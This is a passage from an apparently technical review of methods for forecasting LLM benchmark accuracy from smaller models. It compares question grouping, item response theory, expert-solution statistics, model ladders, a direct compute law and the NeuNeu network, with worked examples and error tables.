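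Finer measurement doesn't always produce a straight line. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model must copy an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting dates in a strange format. On five, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, leaving too few data points to judge.

Hu and colleagues show that a task with many steps can't explain this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The values of −ln PU for the steps add up, and the easy steps soon contribute almost nothing. The total then depends mainly on the step that improves most slowly, so progress on this scale slows down. They suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a problem, with a better one taking over as the model grows. Suppose −ln PU is 8 × N^(−0.1) for one way and 20 × N^(−0.5) for another,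 where N is the size relative to the smallest model. The first way succeeds more often up to about ten times that size. At 100 times the size, it succeeds only 0.6% of the time, while the second succeeds 14% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that a curve of this kind fits their results, but they describe their test of the explanation as superficial.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to each group of similar questions. A separate curve for each question is noisy, and one curve for a whole benchmark mixes questions that behave differently.

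Grouping addresses the same mismatch that separated GPT-4's mean log pass rate from its average pass rate. A loss curve predicts the average loss, but accuracy depends on the average probability of a correct answer, which is 13.5% for two questions with losses of 2 and 20.9% for losses of 1 and 3. The wider the spread in difficulty, the less the average loss reveals about the score. (The paper prints the correction for this spread as the variance of the losses divided by twice their mean. That expression works for pass rates, while for losses the correction is about half the variance times exp(−mean). The curve that the researchers fit leaves the term out, so the slip doesn't affect their forecasts.)

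Their method has five steps:

1. Have each small model answer every question 100 times, and list its pass rates in order of model size.
2. Group questions with similar lists, keeping at least ten in each group and setting outliers aside.
3. Fit a curve to each group, and discard groups whose curve is too flat or has too low a ceiling.
4. Extend the remaining curves to the large model's compute, and average them according to the size of each group.
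5. Convert this average into a score for the whole benchmark.

The curve for a group is

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a × C^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, a and b set how accuracy rises with compute C, and c lowers the maximum accuracy to allow for ambiguous questions or gaps in the training data. The researchers keep a group only if a is above 1, b is above 0.1 and c is between 0 and 1.

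Last, they plot existing models' scores on the kept questions against their scores on the full benchmark, and fit a smooth rising curve that runs from 0% on both to 100% on both. If models with 70% and 80% on the kept questions had 56% and 67% on the full benchmark, a predicted 75% on the kept questions would become about 61% on the full benchmark. This lets the forecast cover questions that the small models can't answer at all, as long as models keep improving on those questions as they improve on the others.

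Xu and colleagues at ByteDance trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters on the same data distribution. They used the first eight to predict the ninth's performance on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict loss, then convert it to a score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
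| One exponential curve in compute | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| One curve for pass rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Several power laws joined together | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Groups of questions, without step 5 | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Full method | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The full method had the smallest error on only two of the eight benchmarks, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. At least one alternative did better on each of the others, but not always the same one. The method's main benefit is therefore that it avoids large errors, which matters to a developer who can't know beforehand which simpler curve will work.

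The average error of 1.55 points may be optimistic, because it comes from a single large model and depends on technical choices. Other ways of forming the groups gave average errors of 2.5 to 3.4 points on the same model. Dropping the guessing term g raised the error on BIG-Bench Hard from 0.5 to 11.7 points. The method also uses the same pass rates to form the groups and to fit the curves. Each pass rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so some groups probably look more regular than they are.

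They then used the groups to predict the performance of a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters (here 32 billion) for each token. The average error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11, compared with 3.95 and 7.86 for the single exponential curve. Most of the advantage disappeared, so question groups from one architecture seem to be of limited use for another.

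Step 5 creates a harder problem for a developer at the frontier. Xu and colleagues could calibrate the conversion with outside models such as Qwen2-72B, which is about the size of their target. A developer building the strongest model yet has no comparable model to use, so the end of the conversion curve would rest on the assumption that a model that scores 100% on the kept questions also scores 100% on the rest.

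### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory offers another way to handle questions of unequal difficulty. It gives each model an ability and each question its own parameters, so a developer can estimate a new model's ability from a few well-chosen questions. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_j × (θ_i − z_j)))

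θ_i is the model's ability, z_j is the question's difficulty, and d_j is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, add the assumption that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

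θ = a × ln C + b

The predicted score on a benchmark is the average of P over the benchmark's questions. In the made-up example below, ability rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute. The three questions have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, and each has a discrimination of 2.

| Compute | Ability | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 33% |
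| 10 | 2 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 100 | 3 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |

A developer with only the first two models could predict the hard question's rise from 2% to 50% if they already knew how difficult the question was.

The researchers tested this with the DataDecide models, which were trained on 25 data mixtures and have 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They had results from 6,612 checkpoints on 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated the questions' parameters using models from five randomly chosen mixtures. For models from the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question to be as informative as possible given the earlier answers. That is about 1.3% of the questions, a reduction of about 98.7% rather than the 99.9% the paper claims.

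Their preferred version replaces right-or-wrong results with the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, which gives more information per question. In a simulation of the simpler model without a discrimination parameter, two test-takers were enough to recover the questions' difficulties almost perfectly, compared with at least 64 when the data were only right or wrong. However, the simulated probabilities had very little noise and came from the same formula that the researchers then fitted. Madaan and colleagues had earlier found that item response theory did little to reduce the variance of benchmark scores.

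The main test was how well the new method ranked data mixtures, measured by the fraction of pairs in the right order at 1 billion parameters. The method matched the usual two-step forecast of the correct answer's probability on ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU. It did better than the alternatives on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SIQA, and showed no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

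Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, so a BoolQ question does little to show which of two models is better. They also call HellaSwag extremely noisy. That claim is harder to accept, because HellaSwag scores varied least between seeds in the 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained. The problem may be Truong and colleagues' method rather than the benchmark.

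Abilities did carry over between related tests. The researchers estimated ability on the easier half of each benchmark and used it to predict the curve on the harder half. They also used ability on ARC Easy to predict the curve on ARC Challenge, and the two sets of abilities had a correlation of 0.99. In a smaller experiment with finished models, the correlation between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.80.

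These predictions use question difficulties that the researchers had already estimated from other models, including large ones, which is the main obstacle to a real forecast. If no existing model answers a question correctly, the question's difficulty could be 4 or 10, and the data can't distinguish the two. Truong and colleagues accept that the method is therefore limited to established benchmarks, and that difficulties may change with the test conditions. The two-parameter formula also falls to zero for weak models instead of levelling off at chance. The main test was about rankings, so it doesn't directly measure how far a forecast accuracy would be from the true one.

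### Reading an expert's solution

Two models that both fail a problem may still differ measurably in how well they predict an expert's solution to it. Suppose the solution contains the phrase "so the remainder is 3". Given the text before "3", a weak model might rank "3" as the ninth most likely next token, while a better one might rank it second.

In the May 2026 paper on proxy metrics, Patel and colleagues turn this idea into a set of 80 statistics. The model reads an expert's solution once, without generating any text, and the evaluator records ten measures of its predictions at each token, including the loss, the rank of the expert's token, whether that token is among the model's top one, two, three or five choices, and how spread out the probabilities are. The evaluator then averages each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model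 is uncertain. The statistics cover only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using the whole solution.

Changing what is measured is meant to fix two problems at once. General text contains few tokens that matter for a hard reasoning task, and the benchmark score can stay near zero until late in training.

In the first test, the researchers ranked the same 18 reasoning models for which loss on general text had worked poorly, using six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They learned how to combine the statistics from a random 60% of the models' scores on four benchmarks, then checked the ranking on the other two. They repeated this for all 15 possible pairs of held-out benchmarks, drawing a random 60% of the models each time. The table shows the average rank correlation with the true order.

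| Ranking method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

The improvement from 0.36 to 0.81 is large, and it held on each of the six benchmarks, where the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. But the researchers measured it on all 18 models, including those they had used to learn the combination, so only the benchmarks were entirely new. Loss on web text is also a weak baseline for models as varied as these. Anyone with scores on four reasoning benchmarks could instead rank the models by their average score, and comparing against that ranking would show how much the 80 statistics add.

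The same idea helped to rank training data. A single statistic correctly ordered more than 85% of the pairs among 25 corpora, using models trained on each corpus with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking the corpora equally well by small models' benchmark scores took over a tenth of the target's compute.

The third test is closest to the problem of extrapolation. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining to predict benchmark accuracy at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. They compared the errors, in percentage points, of curves based on an expert-solution statistic, on web-text loss and on compute.

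| Benchmark | Expert solutions | Web-text loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| SIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

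The expert-solution curve had less than half the average error of either alternative, but it was best on only five of the ten benchmarks. The researchers call it comparable to the best curve on the other five, which is true of BoolQ, PIQA and SIQA. But on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA it missed by 5 to 7 points, while another curve was almost exact.

The test also followed a single model through training, so it does not show that the curve continues from small models to large ones. The forecast seems to have used the statistic's measured value at the final checkpoint, which a developer would also have to predict. In a separate experiment, the researchers extrapolated such statistics to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of their range over training. That would add little to the forecast's error, but the extrapolation covered a much shorter gap than the forecast did.

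The method requires written solutions to the tasks, so it can't be used on problems that neither people nor existing models can solve. For the 18-model ranking, three strong open models served as the experts who wrote the solutions. The researchers kept solutions with wrong answers, so the experts need not be perfect, but they did not test how much worse the forecasts become with weaker experts. Style is another possible problem, because a model trained on text like an expert's may predict the wording of its solutions well without being better at the task.

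A developer also needs known scores to choose among the 80 statistics, because none was best in every setting. The best one for comparing finished models was not the best for choosing data. The 80 statistics form 82,160 possible sets of three, and with only about 11 models to learn from, some sets will fit well by luck. A forecast made during training must take its known scores from early checkpoints, so accuracy must already have begun to rise. Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice tests and have not yet shown that the method can predict when scores on a hard reasoning benchmark will rise above zero.

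## Proposals that change how the forecast is made

Expert-solution statistics and question groups change what a developer measures on small models. Other proposals keep ordinary accuracy as the target but change how the developer predicts the large model's accuracy from the small models' results.

### Two steps from a ladder of small models

The usual calculation predicts a loss from the size of the training run, then converts the loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on two large models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They fitted the standard scaling law to the loss on each task's correct answers, measured in bits per byte, and used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. Both steps have separate constants for each task.

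The ladder consists of 16 small models. They come in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens. They used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest training run on the ladder. Training all 16 small models took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets together.

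The researchers fitted the loss formula's five constants to the final losses of the 16 models. They fitted the S-shaped curve to far more data, about 1,400 points, because every checkpoint saved during training also has a task loss and an accuracy. They smoothed these values, dropped the first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the curve sensible on tasks where the small models barely beat chance.

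The table shows how far the forecasts missed, in percentage points. A minus sign means that the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | 7B, measured | 7B, error | 13B, measured | 13B, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.0 | −0.6 | 51.6 | −0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.0 | −0.8 | 83.0 | −0.9 |
| SIQA | 59.9 | −1.2 | 61.6 | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 81.3 | +1.2 | 83.2 | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | +3.1 | 74.1 | +3.5 |
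| OpenBookQA | 49.4 | −5.2 | 48.6 | −3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 84.6 | −8.0 | 87.2 | −10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 61.9 | −10.4 | 63.8 | −11.1 |

The forecasts for the first four benchmarks were good, especially over such a long gap. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on these harder tasks often varied more between neighbouring checkpoints. But noise in the targets can't explain all of the error, so the fitted curves must also have been wrong at that distance. In the 1-billion-parameter models that Heineman and colleagues tested, ARC Challenge scores spanned only 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints, whereas the forecasts here missed by 10 and 11 points in the same direction.

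Two choices made the test easier. The researchers dropped BoolQ and WinoGrande from their set of ten benchmarks because scores on them did not rise steadily on the ladder. They also scored the full text of the answers, since models of this size can't yet use option letters. The MMLU forecast therefore can't be used to predict the option-letter score that developers often publish. The forecast is for the OLMo 2 models before the second stage of their pretraining.

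### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the loss altogether. If Q is accuracy and C is training compute, their law is

−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are positive constants, fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding score, but it applies to the average accuracy, which is what developers publish.

In this formula, accuracy starts from zero, which is wrong for a multiple-choice test. For these tests, the researchers first rescale the accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

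Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

They measured the chance level instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. These models scored 21.5% on ARC Challenge and 29.2% on ARC Easy, although random guessing would give about 25% on both.

Suppose two small models take a four-option test with a chance level of 25%. One used 10^20 FLOP and scored 40%, and the other used 10^21 FLOP and scored 55%. The forecast for 10^22 FLOP works like this:

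| Compute (FLOP) | Accuracy | Rescaled accuracy Q′ | −ln Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 40% | 0.200 | 1.609 |
| 10^21 | 55% | 0.400 | 0.916 |
| 10^22 | 69.5% (forecast) | 0.594 | 0.522 |

The tenfold increase in compute multiplied −ln Q′ by 0.916/1.609 = 0.569, which corresponds to an α of 0.245. Another tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.569, giving 0.522. Reversing the logarithm and the rescaling gives a forecast of 69.5%. If noise had made the larger model's score 2 points too high, the forecast would have been 72.8%, or 3.3 points too high.

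The curve is a lopsided S when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It is steepest when Q′ is about 0.37, or 53% accuracy on a four-option test, and flattens slowly after that. Its ends are fixed in advance at chance and 100%, so only the location and steepness of the climb depend on the data.

The rescaling makes scores near chance very sensitive to noise. At 55% accuracy, an error of 1 point changes −ln Q′ by about 0.03. At 27%, the same error changes it by 0.4 to 0.7. A model that happens to score 24% has a negative Q′, which has no logarithm. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. This is sensible, but it means the law can't be used to forecast when performance on a task still at chance will start to improve.

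### How well the direct law worked

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to about 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they used about 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They also fitted the broken scaling law of Caballero and colleagues, with one transition, to the same runs. The table groups their twelve benchmarks by the kind of answer required. Relative error is the error as a percentage of the measured score.

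| Kind of benchmark | Direct law, points | Direct law, relative | Broken law, points | Broken law, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (6) | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.3 | 3.1% |
| Short answer or last word (3) | 2.3 | 5.6% | 1.7 | 4.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5.6 | 9.7% | 8.1 | 13.9% |
| Programming (2) | 1.6 | 9.3% | 1.8 | 7.5% |
| All twelve | 2.0 | 4.7% | 2.5 | 5.0% |

The two laws were about equally accurate. Each was better on six benchmarks, but the direct law had a slightly lower average error because it avoided some of the broken law's larger misses. The relative errors on programming look high mainly because the scores were low. On LBPP, a set of Python problems, the direct law missed by only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the measured score.

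These errors look larger when compared with how much accuracy changed. Between 6 × 10^21 FLOP and the largest run, the accuracy predicted by the fitted law rises by about 10 points on ARC Challenge, 8 on HellaSwag and 23 on GSM8K. (The paper's table of constants seems to list ln A and e^(−α) in place of A and α. These figures assume that it does, and they agree with the measured scores.) The forecasts were off by 0.7, 3.0 and 5.6 points respectively. On HellaSwag, the error was more than a third of the change, so a developer would have learned the direction and rough size of the gain but not much more.

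The law also has a version for models trained on more or fewer tokens per parameter:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Krajewski and colleagues held out all runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and all those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. Their law's average error on these runs was 1.8 points. Like the simpler law, it assumes that a large enough model would score 100%, so on a benchmark with many faulty answer keys, such as the original FrontierMath, it would eventually predict scores that no model can reach. Krajewski and colleagues offer a variant with a lower ceiling, but it adds a constant that may be hard to estimate from small runs.

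### Why two steps can do worse than one

Krajewski and colleagues also made two-step forecasts from the same runs, using the log answer probability as the intermediate quantity. They tried both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to convert it into accuracy.

| Method | Typical error on the fitted runs | Forecast error | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
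| Broken law | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.7% |
| Two steps, straight line | 2.3 points | 4.4 points | 6.7% |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve | 1.7 points | 4.7 points | 6.4% |

The paper describes these errors as averages over all the benchmarks, but the figures for the direct and broken laws match the averages for only five multiple-choice tests: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The advantage, a 2% error compared with 6 to 7%, therefore seems to apply to those five. The direct law's error on all twelve benchmarks is 4.7%.

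The two-step method does worse because errors from both steps enter the result. To a first approximation,

error in accuracy = slope × error in predicted loss + error of the curve at the true loss

The slope is how fast accuracy changes with loss. The two parts can be separated in the ladder study because Bhagia and colleagues also fed the large models' true task loss into their curves. The next table shows both parts for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

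| Benchmark | Error from the curve | Error from the predicted loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | −4.7 | −5.7 | −10.4 |
| ARC Easy | −3.8 | −4.2 | −8.0 |
| OpenBookQA | −4.1 | −1.1 | −5.2 |
| SIQA | +2.8 | −4.0 | −1.2 |

On the two ARC benchmarks, the predicted loss was too high and the curve gave too low an accuracy for any given loss, so the errors added up. On SIQA, the two errors had opposite signs and mostly cancelled, so the good forecast was partly luck.

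A direct fit has errors too, but it is chosen to match accuracy, which is what the developer wants to predict. A two-step forecast fits a formula to the losses and a separate curve to accuracy at the measured losses, so neither fit corrects for the other's errors.

Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-step methods often fitted the small runs better than the direct ones but still forecast worse. This happened on ARC Challenge, where the S-shaped version fitted better than the broken law, but their averages show the opposite. The broken law is a better example of a close fit that didn't help, because it had the smallest error on the small runs but a larger forecast error than the direct law.

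The broken law has six constants for each benchmark, compared with two for the direct law. With six, the curve can fit noise in the small runs, and those runs do little to constrain it at larger scales. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the broken law to all their runs, the curves for GSM8K and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, matched the measured scores well. But the fitted constants imply that accuracy on GSM8K would approach 152% with unlimited compute, and that accuracy on TriviaQA would never exceed 51%.

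Other evidence on whether one step or two works better is mixed. When Xu and colleagues at ByteDance forecast the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model, their two-step baseline missed by 5.3 points on average, compared with 3.1 for a single exponential curve in compute. But Bhagia and colleagues found that two steps worked better than one on MMLU and HellaSwag, while a different design worked better on some other tasks. The small models Bhagia and colleagues used were much weaker than Apple's, which may explain the difference. If most of the small models score only slightly above chance, their accuracy is a poor guide to the trend, while their task loss is already falling steadily.

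A developer might therefore still prefer to forecast in two steps when its small models are weak. Task loss can be extrapolated even from models that are guessing, although converting it into accuracy requires some models that do better than chance. The developer could use existing models from elsewhere for the conversion, but differences in training data may shift the curve relating loss to accuracy.

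Forecasting in two steps also gets more data from a few training runs. Bhagia and colleagues got 1,400 points for fitting the S-shaped curve from 16 runs, while a direct law fitted to final scores would have had only 16 points. When a forecast fails, the developer can also check which step went wrong. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was nearly right and the error came mainly from the curve, so training more small models to improve the loss forecast would have helped little.

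### A neural network that forecasts the rest of a run

Every method so far assumes a formula for the shape of the curve. Hu and colleagues at New York University (not the team behind PassUntil) trained a neural network to learn the possible shapes from the histories of other models. They call it NeuNeu, for "neural neural scaling laws". Given the beginning of a training run, it forecasts accuracy at later checkpoints.

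The network receives two kinds of information:

- the accuracies measured so far on one task, with the amount of training between them;
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary web text.

For example, the network might be given accuracies of 50% and then 60% one unit of training later, and have to predict the accuracy after five more units. Measuring training in relative units lets the network apply the same patterns to models of different sizes. It receives each token's probability separately because the average hides differences between models.

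Four convolutional layers compress the token probabilities into a single vector. A small transformer, the same type of network as most language models, then combines this vector with the accuracies. The whole network has 19.5 million parameters and makes a forecast in a few seconds on a laptop processor.

Hu and colleagues trained the network on data from 144 DataDecide training runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 text datasets. With 66 tasks, this gave 9,504 accuracy histories. They hid random checkpoints from the network during training so that it would learn to handle gaps in the histories.

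NeuNeu outputs five values, intended as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the accuracy. Each has its own training penalty. For the 90th percentile, a value that is 5 points too low is penalised nine times as much as one that is 5 points too high, so the average penalty is lowest when the true accuracy exceeds the value only 10% of the time. The 50th percentile is used as the forecast, and the 10th and 90th form an interval that should contain the true accuracy 80% of the time.

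### NeuNeu's results and the help it gets

Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs with a new seed, on runs trained on C4, which they had kept out of NeuNeu's training data, and on models from other families, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure transformer. NeuNeu's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average over the 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a separate logistic curve for each task. Its intervals contained 77.6% of the measured accuracies, close to the intended 80%. This is an overall figure, so the intervals may be less reliable for unusual models. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no calibrated intervals.

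In each test, NeuNeu was given the first 20% of the run it was forecasting. A developer can therefore use it to decide whether to continue a large run that is a fifth complete, but not whether to start one, because there is no data from the run yet. The extrapolation gap is also at most a factor of five, all within one model's training run.

NeuNeu and the logistic curves each had information the other lacked. The curves were given the true average loss at each later checkpoint but none of the run's accuracies, so they could not adjust if a model scored 3 points higher than others at the same loss. A fairer comparison would use a logistic curve shifted to pass through the accuracies from the first 20% of the run. Repeating the last observed score would also be a useful baseline, since many of these small models' scores change little.

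LC-PFN, a general-purpose network for extending learning curves, was given the first 20% of the run but performed only about as well as the logistic curves. Having the start of the run is therefore not enough unless the network has also learned how language models' scores usually develop. Without any token probabilities, NeuNeu still achieved about 90% of its improvement over the logistic curves. Replacing the token probabilities with their average brought no benefit over using the accuracies alone. This supports the idea that averages discard useful information, but that information accounts for only about 10% of NeuNeu's improvement.

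NeuNeu can also forecast tasks it was not trained on. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 randomly chosen tasks, its error on them was no higher. This is less surprising given that 57 of the 66 tasks are MMLU subjects. About 11 of the 13 withheld tasks were probably among them, and the network had been trained on dozens of similar ones.

Given the first fifth of each of two training runs, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would end up better 76.6% of the time. The logistic curves were right 63.7% of the time, and guessing would be right 50%.

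### The methods compared

| Method | Information used | Extrapolation gap | Tasks | Average error | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | Size, tokens, task loss and accuracy of 16 small models | About 80 and 200 | 8 multiple-choice | 3.8 and 4.2 points | Scores must rise steadily on the small models |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute, answer probability and accuracy of smaller models | Up to 6.7 | Apparently 5 multiple-choice | 4.7 points | One training recipe |
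| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute and accuracy of smaller models | Up to 6.7 | 12 of several kinds | 2.0 points | One recipe; fitted runs at least 5 points above chance |
| Broken law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute and accuracy of smaller models | Up to 6.7 | 12 of several kinds | 2.5 points | One recipe; enough runs to fit six constants |
| NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | First 20% of the run itself, plus 144 other runs | Up to 5, within one run | 66, of which 57 are MMLU subjects | 2.0 points | The run has already started |
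| Logistic curve (Hu and colleagues) | True later loss of the run, plus 144 other runs | None for the loss | The same 66 | 3.6 points | Someone else must forecast the loss |

The error column can't be read as a ranking, because the forecasts differed greatly in difficulty. The ladder and the direct law can be compared more closely on the four benchmarks they share. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the ladder's errors were smaller than the direct law's, even though it extrapolated at least ten times as far. On the two ARC benchmarks, its errors were at least four times as large. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same models at the same extrapolation distance, so neither is clearly better under equal conditions.

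### Whether accuracy scales predictably

Krajewski and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that task performance can't be forecast reliably, citing the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues as an example of that view. In that study, only 39% of 46 tasks followed a smooth curve. The direct law produced usable forecasts on all twelve benchmarks, which may seem to refute the earlier finding.

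It does refute the strong claim that accuracy on single tasks can't be forecast at all. But the two studies looked at different tasks. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks on which larger models are known to do better, while the other study's 46 tasks included some on which scores fell or changed direction as the loss improved. The direct law can't fit those tasks, because A and α are positive and it can therefore only describe a rising curve. Krajewski and colleagues warn that results on mixed or threshold-based tasks can look step-like or change direction.

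The forecast also depends on the training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues trained some models on C4 alone. These models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, and they scored more than 10 points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks. The law fitted those eight well, but a researcher who had only the C4 models would have concluded that several of the others had no trend.

Scale explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. The largest model behind the 46-task count used about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, almost exactly where the fitted range of the direct law ends. Krajewski and colleagues therefore found smooth curves in the same compute range where Lourie and colleagues found many irregular ones. The two studies differ in which models and tasks they examined, and in whether they kept runs that scored near chance.

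The same benchmark can be irregular for one developer and predictable for another, as WinoGrande was. Bhagia and colleagues left it out because its scores didn't rise steadily on their ladder, while the direct law forecast its scores to within 1.2 points. The Apple models used to fit that law reached higher compute than the ladder, and the researchers had removed all runs that scored below about 55%, where scores on a two-option test are mostly noise.

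Bhagia and colleagues started their ladder study with ten benchmarks. They excluded two, forecast four to within about 2 points, and missed the other four by more. The four close forecasts are 40% of the original ten, about the same as the pessimistic count. The match is a coincidence, because the ladder study measured forecast errors and the other study judged the shapes of curves.

Three of the researchers behind the 39% figure, Lourie, Hu and Cho, also worked on NeuNeu. They now argue that existing scaling laws are limited by overly restrictive formulas, not by anything fundamental to the problem. NeuNeu's results support this for most of the tasks they tested. On HellaSwag, its error was 0.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the logistic curve. BoolQ is an exception, because its scores contain little trend for even a flexible method to find. NeuNeu had seen the start of each run and assumed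 no particular curve shape, but its error was still 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always predicting the average score from the training data.
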